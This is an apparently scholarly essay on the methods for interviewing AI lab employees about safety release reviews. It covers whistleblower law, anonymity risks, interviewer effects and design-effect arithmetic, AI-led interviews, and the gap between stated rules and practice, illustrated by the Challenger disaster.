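California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, is the main protection for staff at US labs. Its whistleblower section, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports or using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's rules for AI developers. The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

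LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out several gaps in the law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it isn't clear how many staff that includes. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contractors generally have no protection, although labs often use them for red teaming and safety tests. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue, which may deter companies more. If an employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

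Reports of lawbreaking have wider protection. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework violates SB 53, and any employee may report a violation of law to the government. So if a company skips a safety review that its framework requires before launch, an engineer who reports this to the Attorney General has legal protection.

An engineer would probably have no protection under SB 53 for speaking to a researcher. Researchers aren't among the people to whom the law allows protected reports, and LawAI notes that it doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The law also bans some restrictive contracts, but Tech Policy Press observes that the ban covers only agreements that stop employees from making the protected disclosures, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement can still forbid a research interview.

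European rules protect a wider group of people. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI anonymously report violations and answer follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, has also covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. The explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu says the directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be slow to apply it.

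But the directive protects reports made through "appropriate channels", and a research interview isn't normally one. It allows public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, but few interviews about review procedures would qualify. The protection also depends on having a contract under EU law, according to AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers. Most staff at the big American labs don't have one.

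The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nothing illegal has happened and the harm falls below California's threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, has its own version of these protections.

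All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Even if Grassley's bill passes, it is designed for reports to employers and the authorities.

Researchers should therefore tell interviewees that whistleblower law probably won't protect them. It might protect them if the government did the interviewing, as Field proposed in the August 2026 essay. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who tell a public body holding an inquiry about suspected violations of law. A federal agency that interviewed lab staff might also count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. In either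 case, the law would protect only answers about lawbreaking or catastrophic danger, which leaves out much of what an interviewer wants to know about everyday practice.

### How details identify a speaker

Without legal protection, interviewees mostly rely on anonymity. Removing a name is often not enough, because other details can together identify the person, which qualitative researchers call deductive disclosure. A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff, including 60 safety evaluators. Twelve of the evaluators tested the model launched in June, and three of those twelve attended the final review meeting. Quoting "a safety evaluator who attended the June review" narrows 5,000 people to three. The company can identify those three from the meeting's invitation list, and a colleague may recognise the speaker by a favourite phrase.

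The interviewee may thus be anonymous to the public but not to their employer, which can fire them. LawAI sees the same problem with the anonymous reporting channels that SB 53 requires inside large developers. It expects that companies could work out who made a report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly bar them from trying.

Researchers can describe an interviewee more vaguely, but this removes evidence too. If a quote comes from "a researcher at a frontier lab", readers can't compare the claim with that lab's system card, and the lab can't respond to it. Readers also can't tell whether four complaints concern four companies or one. Participant numbers let readers see that five quotes came from five people, but they also let a determined reader collect everything participant 7 said and combine the details to try to identify them.

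Which identifying details to remove should depend on what the study is trying to show. A paper establishing that a particular model launched before its review was finished has to name the model, so it should leave out the speaker's role and anything about where they were at the time. A study of whether junior staff feel able to delay a launch needs to include the role but can omit the company and date.

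Many researchers also let interviewees approve their quotes, as Field and colleagues did. This is useful because interviewees know better than researchers which details a manager would recognise. But people are most likely to withdraw their most specific and critical remarks, so the published quotes will tend to be milder than the interviews. Events after the interview can make this worse. Someone who spoke freely in September 2026 might have cut a great deal if asked to approve their quotes in the week after the OpenAI dismissals. As a compromise, researchers could let interviewees remove identifying details but not change the substance, and could publish how many quotes were altered or withdrawn, though some people would refuse to take part on those terms.

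### Current staff, former staff and company spokespeople

| Speaker | What they can know | What they may say | What they have reason to stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff, speaking privately | Recent practice in their own team | Opinions, often; internal facts only at some risk | Their own team's good work, or a dispute they want outsiders to influence |
| Former staff | Practice up to the day they left | More than current staff, within any agreement they signed | Their reasons for leaving |
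| Staff the company puts forward | Official procedure, and often senior decisions | What the company has approved | That the procedure works |

Former staff no longer fear being fired, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most work people can. This was useful testimony when Kokotajlo had recently left, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI in late 2026. Kokotajlo also acknowledged partly guessing at why other people had resigned.

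People who leave over safety are also a selected group, since employees who were happy with the reviews had less reason to go. Those who left may be right, and their reasons for leaving may be why they noticed a problem. But interviewing only former staff will probably produce a more critical account than the average employee would give. Agreement from people who stayed helps correct for this, so the colleagues who endorsed Coxon's concerns add to the evidence from the resignation. They could have lost their jobs by agreeing, although they may have been endorsing a general worry and not each factual claim.

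Staff put forward by the company are often the best source on official procedure. They can describe it in detail without risking their jobs, and may have been in meetings that few others attended. But the company chose them, and they know it will read what they say. The memo that OpenAI gave to NPR is the written equivalent of such an interview. It is good evidence of the position OpenAI's leaders wanted staff and the public to hear, but it can't show why the company fired three particular people.

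The company's reply to a critic can still be informative. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers the departure of a researcher named Cunningham, who had studied the economic effects of AI. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded that work. But in an internal message seen by WIRED, Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and was expected to take responsibility for outcomes. He also wrote that it should still talk about hard subjects. The message doesn't prove Cunningham's accusation, but an interviewer could use it to ask, for example, who decides whether a paper is published and whether anyone has recently blocked one.

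## How the interviewer changes the answers

An engineer who is free to talk about a release review may still describe it differently to a manager, a university researcher and a reporter. Survey researchers have studied such interviewer effects for decades, because in a large survey many interviewers ask the same questions and their results can be compared. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews this research and traces the effects through each stage of a survey, from finding and recruiting people to asking the questions and processing the answers.

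It is hard to predict which interviewers will affect answers most. *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the influence of an interviewer's characteristics varies from survey to survey, perhaps with the topic or the sponsor. The characteristics that mattered in most studies were race or ethnicity, experience, interviewing style and similarity to the respondent.

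Almost all of this evidence comes from fixed-question surveys of the general public. An interviewer who can reword questions and follow up has more chances to influence the answers. The survey results therefore suggest what kinds of effects to expect in interviews at a lab, but not how large they will be.

### Who the interviewer is

Much of the evidence on interviewer identity comes from American surveys about race. *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, an analysis of national election surveys, found that Black respondents were much more likely to express warmth toward white people when the interviewer was white. Pew Research Center (2017) describes such shifts as a form of social desirability bias, since most people don't want to offend the "polite stranger" who has called them. The polite answer depends on the interviewer's actual or perceived identity.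 Among nonwhite respondents who spoke to a white interviewer by telephone, 73% guessed the interviewer's race correctly and 22% guessed wrong.

If politeness causes the bias, people should be franker when nobody is listening. *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites’ Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes* tested this with white respondents to a 2008 election survey, who gave their views of Black people privately on a computer and then, weeks or months later, aloud to an interviewer. The private answers were only slightly more negative. Everyone used the computer first, so part of the difference could come from repeating the questions or from events in between.

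Having engineers interview engineers may not make the answers more accurate. *Interviewer effects in public health surveys*, a review, found surprisingly little evidence that matching interviewers to respondents improves response rates or accuracy. *Race-Matching* collected interviewers' reactions to being paired with respondents of their own race. Some thought that people became more honest once they noticed the match, but a respondent who relaxes and talks more may sound more honest without being so.

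### Whom the interviewer represents

The Afrobarometer surveys of public opinion in Africa end by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, used the answers to look for self-censorship. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of people who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who didn't think so. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

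Tannenberg found the same pattern among more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. Respondents' beliefs about who sponsored the survey made more difference to their political answers in more autocratic countries, but didn't affect their answers to harmless questions, such as how much they trusted their neighbours. The study was observational, so the pattern may arise because people who like the president are readier to assume that a survey comes from the government. But that alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap is larger in more autocratic countries. Other researchers found no systematic bias of this kind in Afrobarometer data from eight countries, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

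In one round of the Afrobarometer survey, 38% of respondents believed that the government was behind it, even though the interviewers had introduced themselves as working for an independent organisation. An interviewer who tells lab staff that a study is independent can't assume that they believe it. Afrobarometer's last question, which asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, would be worth copying.

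Experiments have found smaller effects. For *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009), Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues invited 3,000 people who had completed one web survey to take another. They told each person that the sponsor was one of three fictitious organisations, chosen at random: a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence or a centre for the study of crime. The sponsor barely changed who took part, with response rates between 66% and 68%, but it seemed to change some answers. When the sponsor was one of the two coalitions, supporters of gun control became somewhat more supportive than before and opponents more opposed, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

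In *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2020) found no evidence that naming a university or a marketing firm as the sponsor affected the quality of the answers. This fits the other results, because neither sponsor takes an obvious side or has any power over the respondent, whereas the gun groups take sides and an autocratic government can punish people. A lab employee may have little reason to adjust an answer for a university, some for a campaign group, and the most for anyone who might report back to their manager.

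### Wording, reactions and follow-up

A sponsor can also change what people take a question to mean. In *What is Sexual Harassment?*, Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) asked two groups the same questions about incidents at work. One group received a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from a feminist organisation, and the other a "Work Atmosphere Study" from a neutral institute. As Tourangeau and colleagues describe the results, the first group reported more of the incidents that clearly involved harassment and fewer of those that didn't, and rated every type of incident as more likely to be harassment. The survey's title may have helped them remember relevant cases, shown them which cases the researchers wanted, and influenced how they read ambiguous ones.

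The same could happen with an invitation to a study titled "Safety failures at AI labs". An engineer might remember a launch where the evaluators finished late and count it as a failure. If the title were "How AI teams ship products", the same engineer might describe that launch as a scheduling problem or not mention it at all. Neither title is neutral, so it is safer to ask everyone about specific events, such as when the evaluators delivered their last result and when the model launched.

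Interviewers influence the answers to some questions more than others. In *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, Stefkovics and Ligeti compared 31,270 estimates of this influence, covering 1,004 questions in 28 countries. It was greater for attitude questions and other non-factual questions, and for questions that came later in the survey. An interviewer is therefore more likely to affect the answer to "Would the review stop a dangerous model?" than to "Did you attend the review meeting?" The finding about question order is also a reason to ask about the most important launch early, although many interviewers save sensitive subjects until people have relaxed.

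Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and help to confirm it. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, and argue that online survey experiments are robust to this problem. But an engineer who spends an hour with an interviewer they may meet again has more reason to be obliging than an anonymous person filling in a web form.

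A live interviewer also reacts to the answers. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) lists misread questions, leading probes and non-neutral behaviour among the things that can affect what respondents say. A leading probe such as "So they rushed the review?" suggests an answer, unlike "How long did the review take?" Survey organisations try to control this by training interviewers to read every question as written, but an interviewer who can't explain a confusing question gets worse answers to it. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a more flexible style in a national face-to-face survey. The flexible interviewers got better answers without adding much variation between interviewers. This is encouraging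 for semi-structured interviews, although the interviewers in the survey only clarified set questions and didn't choose new ones.

Interviewers also decide which answers to pursue and for how long. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, gave the same guide to two human interviewers and an AI system, which interviewed 41 students by text chat about getting help with their studies. The median interview lasted about 28 minutes with a human and 29 with the AI, but the humans asked an average of 14 questions and the AI asked 31. The AI also collected 65% more text per student. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the students interviewed by the AI had more to say.

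### How many interviews 24 interviews are worth

If each interviewer pushes answers in a different direction, the result is interviewer variance. If they all push in the same direction, it is interviewer bias. Survey researchers have a formula for the effect of variance. It starts from $\rho$ (rho), the share of all the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between interviewers}}{\text{variance between interviewers} + \text{variance within interviewers}}$$

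If each interviewer conducts $m$ interviews, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. It is how many interviews would be equally informative if interviewers did not affect the answers. It is smaller than the actual number because two people who spoke to the same interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers, so the second interview adds less information than an independent one would.

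Suppose two interviewers conduct 12 interviews each with lab staff, and the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer, $\rho$, is 0.05. The design effect is $1 + 11 \times 0.05 = 1.55$, so the 24 interviews give about as much precision as 15 independent ones. If six interviewers conducted four interviews each, the design effect would fall to 1.15, and the 24 interviews would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

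According to Olson and colleagues, published values of $\rho$ range from 0.001 to 0.20 and are sometimes higher, with medians typically below 0.02. With two interviewers, a $\rho$ of 0.02 would leave about 20 effective interviews, and 0.20 would leave between seven and eight. This reduction matters only for estimates of how common something is, such as the share of staff who trust the review.

A study with a single interviewer can't estimate $\rho$, because estimating the variance between interviewers requires comparing what different interviewers heard. If all 24 engineers sound alarmed, they may be alarmed, or the interviewer may prompt people to sound that way. Adding a second interviewer doesn't help much. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* found that estimates of $\rho$ were unstable even in surveys with 30 to 40 interviewers. In a small study,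 researchers can only take a range of values from other research and show how much their results depend on them.

Researchers also need to assign interviewees to interviewers at random. If one interviewer speaks to everyone from Anthropic and another to everyone from OpenAI, any difference in the answers could come from the companies rather than the interviewers.

The formula doesn't cover bias that all the interviewers share. Suppose half the staff at a lab have seen a model launch before its review was finished, but only a fifth of all staff would admit this to any outsider. Each interviewer would then hear about it from roughly 20% of the staff they interviewed. The interviewers' results would agree, so $\rho$ would be close to zero and the design effect close to 1, but the estimate would be 30 percentage points too low.

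To measure such a bias, researchers need another source for the truth, and Ackermann-Piek and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have one. One exception they cite is a study in which respondents claimed higher grade averages than their university had recorded. For a model launch, a dated record of the review could serve the same purpose as the university's records.

### If the interview is a joint product

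In *The Active Interview* (1995), the sociologists James Holstein and Jaber Gubrium argued that the interviewer and interviewee work out an account together. Talk of bias assumes instead that the interviewee had a true answer before anyone asked. On Holstein and Gubrium's view, it makes no sense to subtract the interviewer's influence, because without the interviewer there would be no account. Researchers should describe that influence instead. Qualitative researchers call this reflexivity, which means examining how their own background, relationships and assumptions shaped what they were told and how they understood it.

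The argument is convincing for some questions about labs and weak for others. An engineer may never have put into words why it was acceptable to launch before the last test finished, and may work out a reason only when an interviewer asks. A different interviewer might have prompted a different reason, and neither would be the "true" one. But the date the test finished doesn't depend on the conversation, so if the engineer gives a wrong date to please the interviewer, the answer is biased in the ordinary sense.

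Researchers who treat interviewers as a source of error should publish how many there were, how many interviews each conducted, how they divided up the interviewees and exactly what they asked. Those who see the interview as a joint product should explain who the interviewers are, who paid them, how they knew the interviewees and what they told them about the study. They should also print each question with its answer, because "It was a formality" means less if the interviewer had just asked, "Would you call the review a formality?"

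These lists don't conflict, and a study of lab staff could easily include both. Even researchers who count and score answers recognise the second concern. Guven and colleagues rated each question-and-answer pair separately, and acknowledge that this ignores how the rest of the conversation shapes an answer's meaning.

### Who might ask the engineer

An engineer who worked on a launch knows far more about it than most interviewers do. Political scientists face a similar imbalance when they interview officials and executives. Lewis Dexter's *Elite and Specialized Interviewing* (1970) recommends letting such people explain what the important questions are, instead of imposing the interviewer's own definition. This is a good way to learn how a review works. It is riskier with a senior manager practiced at presenting the company well, because the manager can steer the conversation away from a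 launch that went badly. An interviewer who already knows the dates and the names of the tests can ask about that launch directly.

Colleagues start with this knowledge, as Anthropic's researchers did when they interviewed the company's own staff. But an engineer may leave out what a colleague obviously knows, and may worry about what the colleague will repeat. Exit interviews, in which employers ask departing staff why they are leaving, raise the same worry, and the interviewers may be too confident about the answers. Johns's *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process* surveyed 57 Australian human resources staff, and about 90% of those who answered thought leavers were honest. The academic research it reviews is much more doubtful, and one author held that most people who resign keep their real reasons to themselves.

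A safety researcher from the same social circle has no power over the engineer's job and will understand a half-finished complaint. The engineer will probably be more open with them, but may also exaggerate worries, since shared worries help hold the circle together. This could have affected the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, who recruited partly through professional contacts.

A loyal engineer interviewed by a known critic of the company may defend a review that they would have complained about to a friend, while an unhappy engineer may share every complaint they had held back. The gun-control experiment is weak evidence for this, since the partisan sponsors seemed to push people further apart. A study by a critic might therefore find staff more divided than they are.

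Engineers know that a journalist wants something to publish. Those who agree to talk often have an outcome in mind, such as stopping a launch, and will choose incidents that help bring it about. These incidents may be real and important, but a reader shouldn't take them as typical.

A regulator can penalise the company, and in some settings giving a regulator a false answer is an offence, so an engineer might prepare with a lawyer and offer few opinions. That caution could make a regulator the best interviewer for getting exact dates, but the worst for finding out whether people trust the review.

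These predictions come from research on other groups, and nobody seems to have tested them by randomly assigning interviewers to lab staff. If they are roughly right, it helps to have different kinds of interviewer ask about the same event. When an engineer gives a friend and a critic the same account of a launch, the engineer is less likely to be saying it just to please the listener.

### AI interviewers

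An AI interviewer might avoid these problems, since it has no friends at the lab and no career. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, two raters who weren't told who had asked the questions scored the students' answers from 1 to 5 for how specific they were. Answers to the human interviewers averaged 3.8, and answers to the AI averaged 3.6. The study was too small to show whether this difference was real, and it couldn't rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points.

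Five of the 20 students who spoke to the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 who spoke to a human did. Students may have found it less embarrassing to refuse a machine, or the AI's constant follow-up questions may have tired them out. If embarrassment is the reason, engineers interviewed about safety by an AI would feel freer to skip questions and have less need to invent answers. But their interviews would also have more gaps, probably on the most sensitive points.

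The human interviewers in the experiment were trained but weren't experts, and they worked by text chat, so they couldn't build trust in person. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers and was far weaker than the best models of 2026. It also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day. They call their study the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. However, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), by Wuttke and colleagues, had already compared the two and documented practical problems that participants had with the AI. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper about the software, reports the same experiment as Guven and colleagues, so it isn't a second confirmation.

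An AI interviewer's follow-up questions also depend on how it judges the interviewee. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates people's expertise from their answers and asks the more expert ones harder questions. Across 246 participants, its estimate matched independently reported expertise 79% of the time. If such a system underrated an engineer, it might never ask them the difficult question about the review.

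Using one AI for every interview removes the variation between interviewers, but not bias. Any habits the model has will affect every transcript, and researchers will have no other interviewer to compare it with. Using several AI interviewers helps only if they are different enough. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared five AI interviewers in 15 studies with 450 people, but all five ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison can show the effects of their different designs, but not of any bias they all get from the model.

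Confidentiality is a particular problem in interviews with AI lab staff. The five earlier AI interviewing systems that Guven and colleagues list, including one by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, all used OpenAI models. A researcher who used such a system through OpenAI's servers to interview an OpenAI engineer would be sending the answers to the engineer's employer. Guven and colleagues ran their model locally, partly to keep control of the interviews, and this seems close to essential when interviewing lab staff.

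A lab could also have its own model question its staff. Some employees might be franker with a machine than with a manager, as the white survey respondents were with a computer. But those respondents had no reason to think their boss would read the answers. Lab staff know how their company stores conversations with its models, and those who expect managers to see the transcripts will probably be careful, whatever the interview's introduction promises.

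The model's questions might also favour the company that trained it. It might accept "we followed the framework" where an outsider would ask for an example. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility. A lab could test both by randomly assigning staff to be interviewed by its own model, an unrelated model on an outside researcher's computer, or a human from outside the company. All three interviewers would use the same guide and finish by asking who the employee thought would read the answers.

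## Stated rules and actual practice

Interviews can give a wrong picture of a release review even when the interviewer has no effect on the answers. An engineer asked "How do reviews work here?" will probably describe the stated rule, under which the evaluators finish their tests, the reviewers read the results, and then the company decides whether to launch. The engineer may sincerely believe this description even if the last three launches went differently.

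Some people answer this way out of caution or loyalty, but research on organisations, accidents and memory suggests that honest people do it too.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, argued in *Theory in Practice* (1974) that people have rules of the form "in this situation, to get that result, do this". They called the rules people give when asked how they act their "espoused theory", and the rules that would explain what they actually do their "theory-in-use". People often don't notice when the two differ.

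*Action Science* (1985), which Argyris wrote with Robert Putnam and Diana McLain Smith, gives the example of a management consultant who says they would handle a disagreement with a client by first defining the disagreement, then discussing with the client what evidence could settle it. A recording of a meeting with a client might show the consultant pushing one view and dismissing the client's.

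Unlike a stated norm, which can belong to a whole organisation, an espoused theory belongs to a person. A product manager might sincerely say "I'd never pressure an evaluator" at a company with no rule against it. If the same manager asks the evaluators twice a day when they'll be finished, the evaluators may well feel pressured.

Argyris and Schön concluded that an observer has to infer a theory-in-use from behaviour and cannot learn it just by asking. As a partial substitute for observation, Argyris had people write out a difficult conversation from memory, with their unspoken thoughts in a second column. An interviewer could ask the manager to do this for the conversation in which an evaluator requested another week. The manager would still be relying on memory, but would find it harder to answer with general principles.

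### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel similarly distinguish between "work as imagined", which is how managers, designers and rule-writers picture a job, and "work as done", which is how people do it with the time and tools they have.

These researchers expect stated rules and actual practice to differ everywhere, because no procedure can anticipate every situation. Workers sometimes protest without striking by "working to rule", or following every instruction exactly. This slows the organisation down, so its normal pace must depend on people departing from the instructions. A gap between rule and practice therefore does not prove danger. For example, an evaluator who replaces an outdated test with a better one has departed from the written procedure but probably made the review safer.

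Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works on safety, adds a category that matters for interviews: "work as disclosed", or what people tell others about their work. An engineer talking to a stranger may state the rule and leave out a workaround simply because the workaround would take ten minutes to explain, while the rule is shorter and the stranger will understand it.

Staff who aren't managers can also be wrong about how work is done. Qian and colleagues' interviewees at Google were wrong about how their coworkers checked data, and a lab's evaluators could be just as wrong about how carefully another team tests.

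### Memory fills gaps with the usual case

An interviewee who is willing to describe a particular review may not remember it. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) examined studies that compared people's reports with records or direct observation, and concluded that, on average, about half of what informants report is "probably incorrect in some way". The studies covered everything from meals to telephone calls, so the kinds of error are more useful to know than the average rate, which shouldn't be applied to lab staff.

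In one of the studies, British government employees reported how much sick leave they had taken over four and a half months. The correct answer came from 192 of the 205 who had taken none (94%), but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some (32%). Most of the mistakes therefore concerned departures from normal attendance. If memory for release reviews works the same way, staff will report reviews that followed the rule more accurately than those that didn't.

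Interviewing several witnesses helps less than it seems to. In another study, only 56% of people known to have signed a petition said they had when asked a little over a year later. Suppose three people sat through a shortened review and each has a 56% chance of remembering that it was short. If they forget independently, the chance that at least one remembers is $1 - 0.44^3$, or about 91%. But if all three fill the gap in memory with the same company rule, they may all report a full review, and an interviewer could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

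To test how people fill such gaps, the anthropologist David Kronenfeld and colleagues asked customers leaving restaurants what the waiters had been wearing. The restaurants had only waitresses. Customers agreed more about what the nonexistent waiters wore than about what the waitresses wore. They also described the music in more detail when the restaurant had played none. Bernard and colleagues suggest that customers accepted what the question assumed and described what a restaurant is normally like, though they warn that the experiment was too simple to prove this. An interviewer who asks "What did the reviewers say about the test results?" runs the same risk. If the reviewers approved the model by message without discussing it, an engineer might still describe a plausible discussion.

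Kronenfeld later tried pressing people on their answers. The experimenters asked people who had attended a talk what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, unlike every other board on campus, but most people said green. When the experimenters kept asking whether they might be mistaken, those who had said blue held firm and most of those who had said green gave way. The study is unpublished, and its result may not hold for interviews with developers' staff. A junior engineer might give way on something they clearly remember if an insistent interviewer seems to know better.

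Experience can make this kind of error more likely. *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* (Freeman, Romney and Freeman, 1987) used principles of memory to predict which mistakes people would make. It concluded that the "best" informants can reveal stable long-term patterns, while the "worst" can reveal the details of a particular event. The chair of a lab's review board, who has attended thirty meetings, might therefore be the right person to ask how reviews usually go. Someone who attended only the June meeting may remember it more accurately than the chair does, because they have no other meetings to confuse it with.

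### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Sometimes the rule itself changes. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records, investigators' interview transcripts and new interviews to trace how engineers had judged these joints over the years.

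The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the gas burned part of one. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, investigated and ran tests. They concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that a second ring would seal it if the first failed.

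Vaughan found a repeated sequence in which a sign of danger appeared, the engineers officially acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, and then they officially accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. Each safe return gave them another reason to accept the next case. By 1985 they regarded damage as within their experience even when the original design did not allow it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own earlier standard and each step seems reasonable to the people taking it.

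The damage got worse in 1985. After one flight that spring, engineers found that a main ring had failed and that gas had reached the backup. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction on flying until someone dealt with the problem, and then waived it for each later flight. Vaughan at first suspected misconduct, but found that NASA's rules allowed waivers and that staff had followed the procedure for granting them.

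Freezing weather was forecast for Challenger's launch. On a call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall objected that the evidence linking cold to damage was weak, since gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

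Suppose a researcher had asked managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in the autumn of 1985 whether NASA ever flew with unresolved safety problems. A manager could have answered honestly that every flight went through a readiness review, and that engineers had studied the O-ring damage and judged the risk acceptable. The honest answer to whether anyone was breaking the rules would have been no. The researcher would probably have concluded that practice matched the rules, because the rules had come to include the exceptions. It would have been better to ask what the engineers had expected the O-rings to look like after a flight in 1981, and what they expected in 1985.

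The findings would also have depended on whom the researcher met. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in an internal memo in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives. An interview with him would have revealed the danger, but not the argument on the final evening, which hadn't happened yet.

Vaughan worked backwards from a disaster, so the case shows how normalisation can happen but not how often it ends badly. Something similar could easily happen at a lab. Evaluators might finish one minor test two days after a launch, for good reason and without harm. At the next launch, three tests might finish late, and a year later staff might call a review complete once the "main" tests are done. An engineer who then says "we always complete the review before launch" would be telling the truth as staff now use the word "complete".

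### The dispute over talk and conduct

Sociologists disagree about how much these problems should count against interviews. Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that researchers too often infer what people do from what they say, and call this error the attitudinal fallacy. They favour ethnography, in which the researcher spends time with people and watches what they do.

Their best-known example is from the 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business refused to serve them. LaPiere later wrote to the businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and Bernard and colleagues report that 92% of those that replied said no. (Jerolmack and Khan write that he phoned the businesses, but he sent letters.) The person who answered a letter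 may not have been the person who had served the couple. Interviews have the same problem when a lab's policy team answers questions about what its evaluators do.

In a more recent study, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' stated willingness to hire Black men with criminal records to how they responded when such men applied. The survey answers implied a callback rate of 61.7%, but the actual rate was 14.7%. These employers behaved worse than they said they would, whereas LaPiere's hotels and restaurants behaved better, so a reader can't correct for the gap by always adjusting answers in the same direction.

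In another of Jerolmack and Khan's examples, which is closer to workplace interviews, factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them thought they were unconsciously answering a different question, such as how often they should go. An engineer asked "How often do you read the full evaluation report?" could easily do the same.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that judging interviews only by whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow. Interviews also show how people classify things, where they draw moral lines and what they imagine their work means. They add that observers can miss important parts of a situation too. Someone watching a review meeting might see a junior evaluator stay silent without knowing that the evaluator's visa depends on the job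 or that they had already objected in private.

*What good are interviews for thinking about culture?* (Pugh, 2013) describes four kinds of information in interviews. The "honorable" is how people present themselves as admirable. The "schematic" is how they see the world, which often shows in their metaphors and jokes. The "visceral" is what they feel, and "meta-feelings" are how they feel about those feelings. For example, an evaluator might call a launch perfectly safe, then later admit to being embarrassed by how relieved they were when it was delayed. Pugh would keep both statements and ask what the contradiction means, rather than try to decide which is the evaluator's real view.

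Tavory (2020) summarizes the dispute in *Interviews and Inference* and notes that critics of the attitudinal fallacy also argue that talk is a kind of action. This is true of a release review, which consists largely of people talking. But what someone tells an interviewer months later is a different action from what they said in the review.

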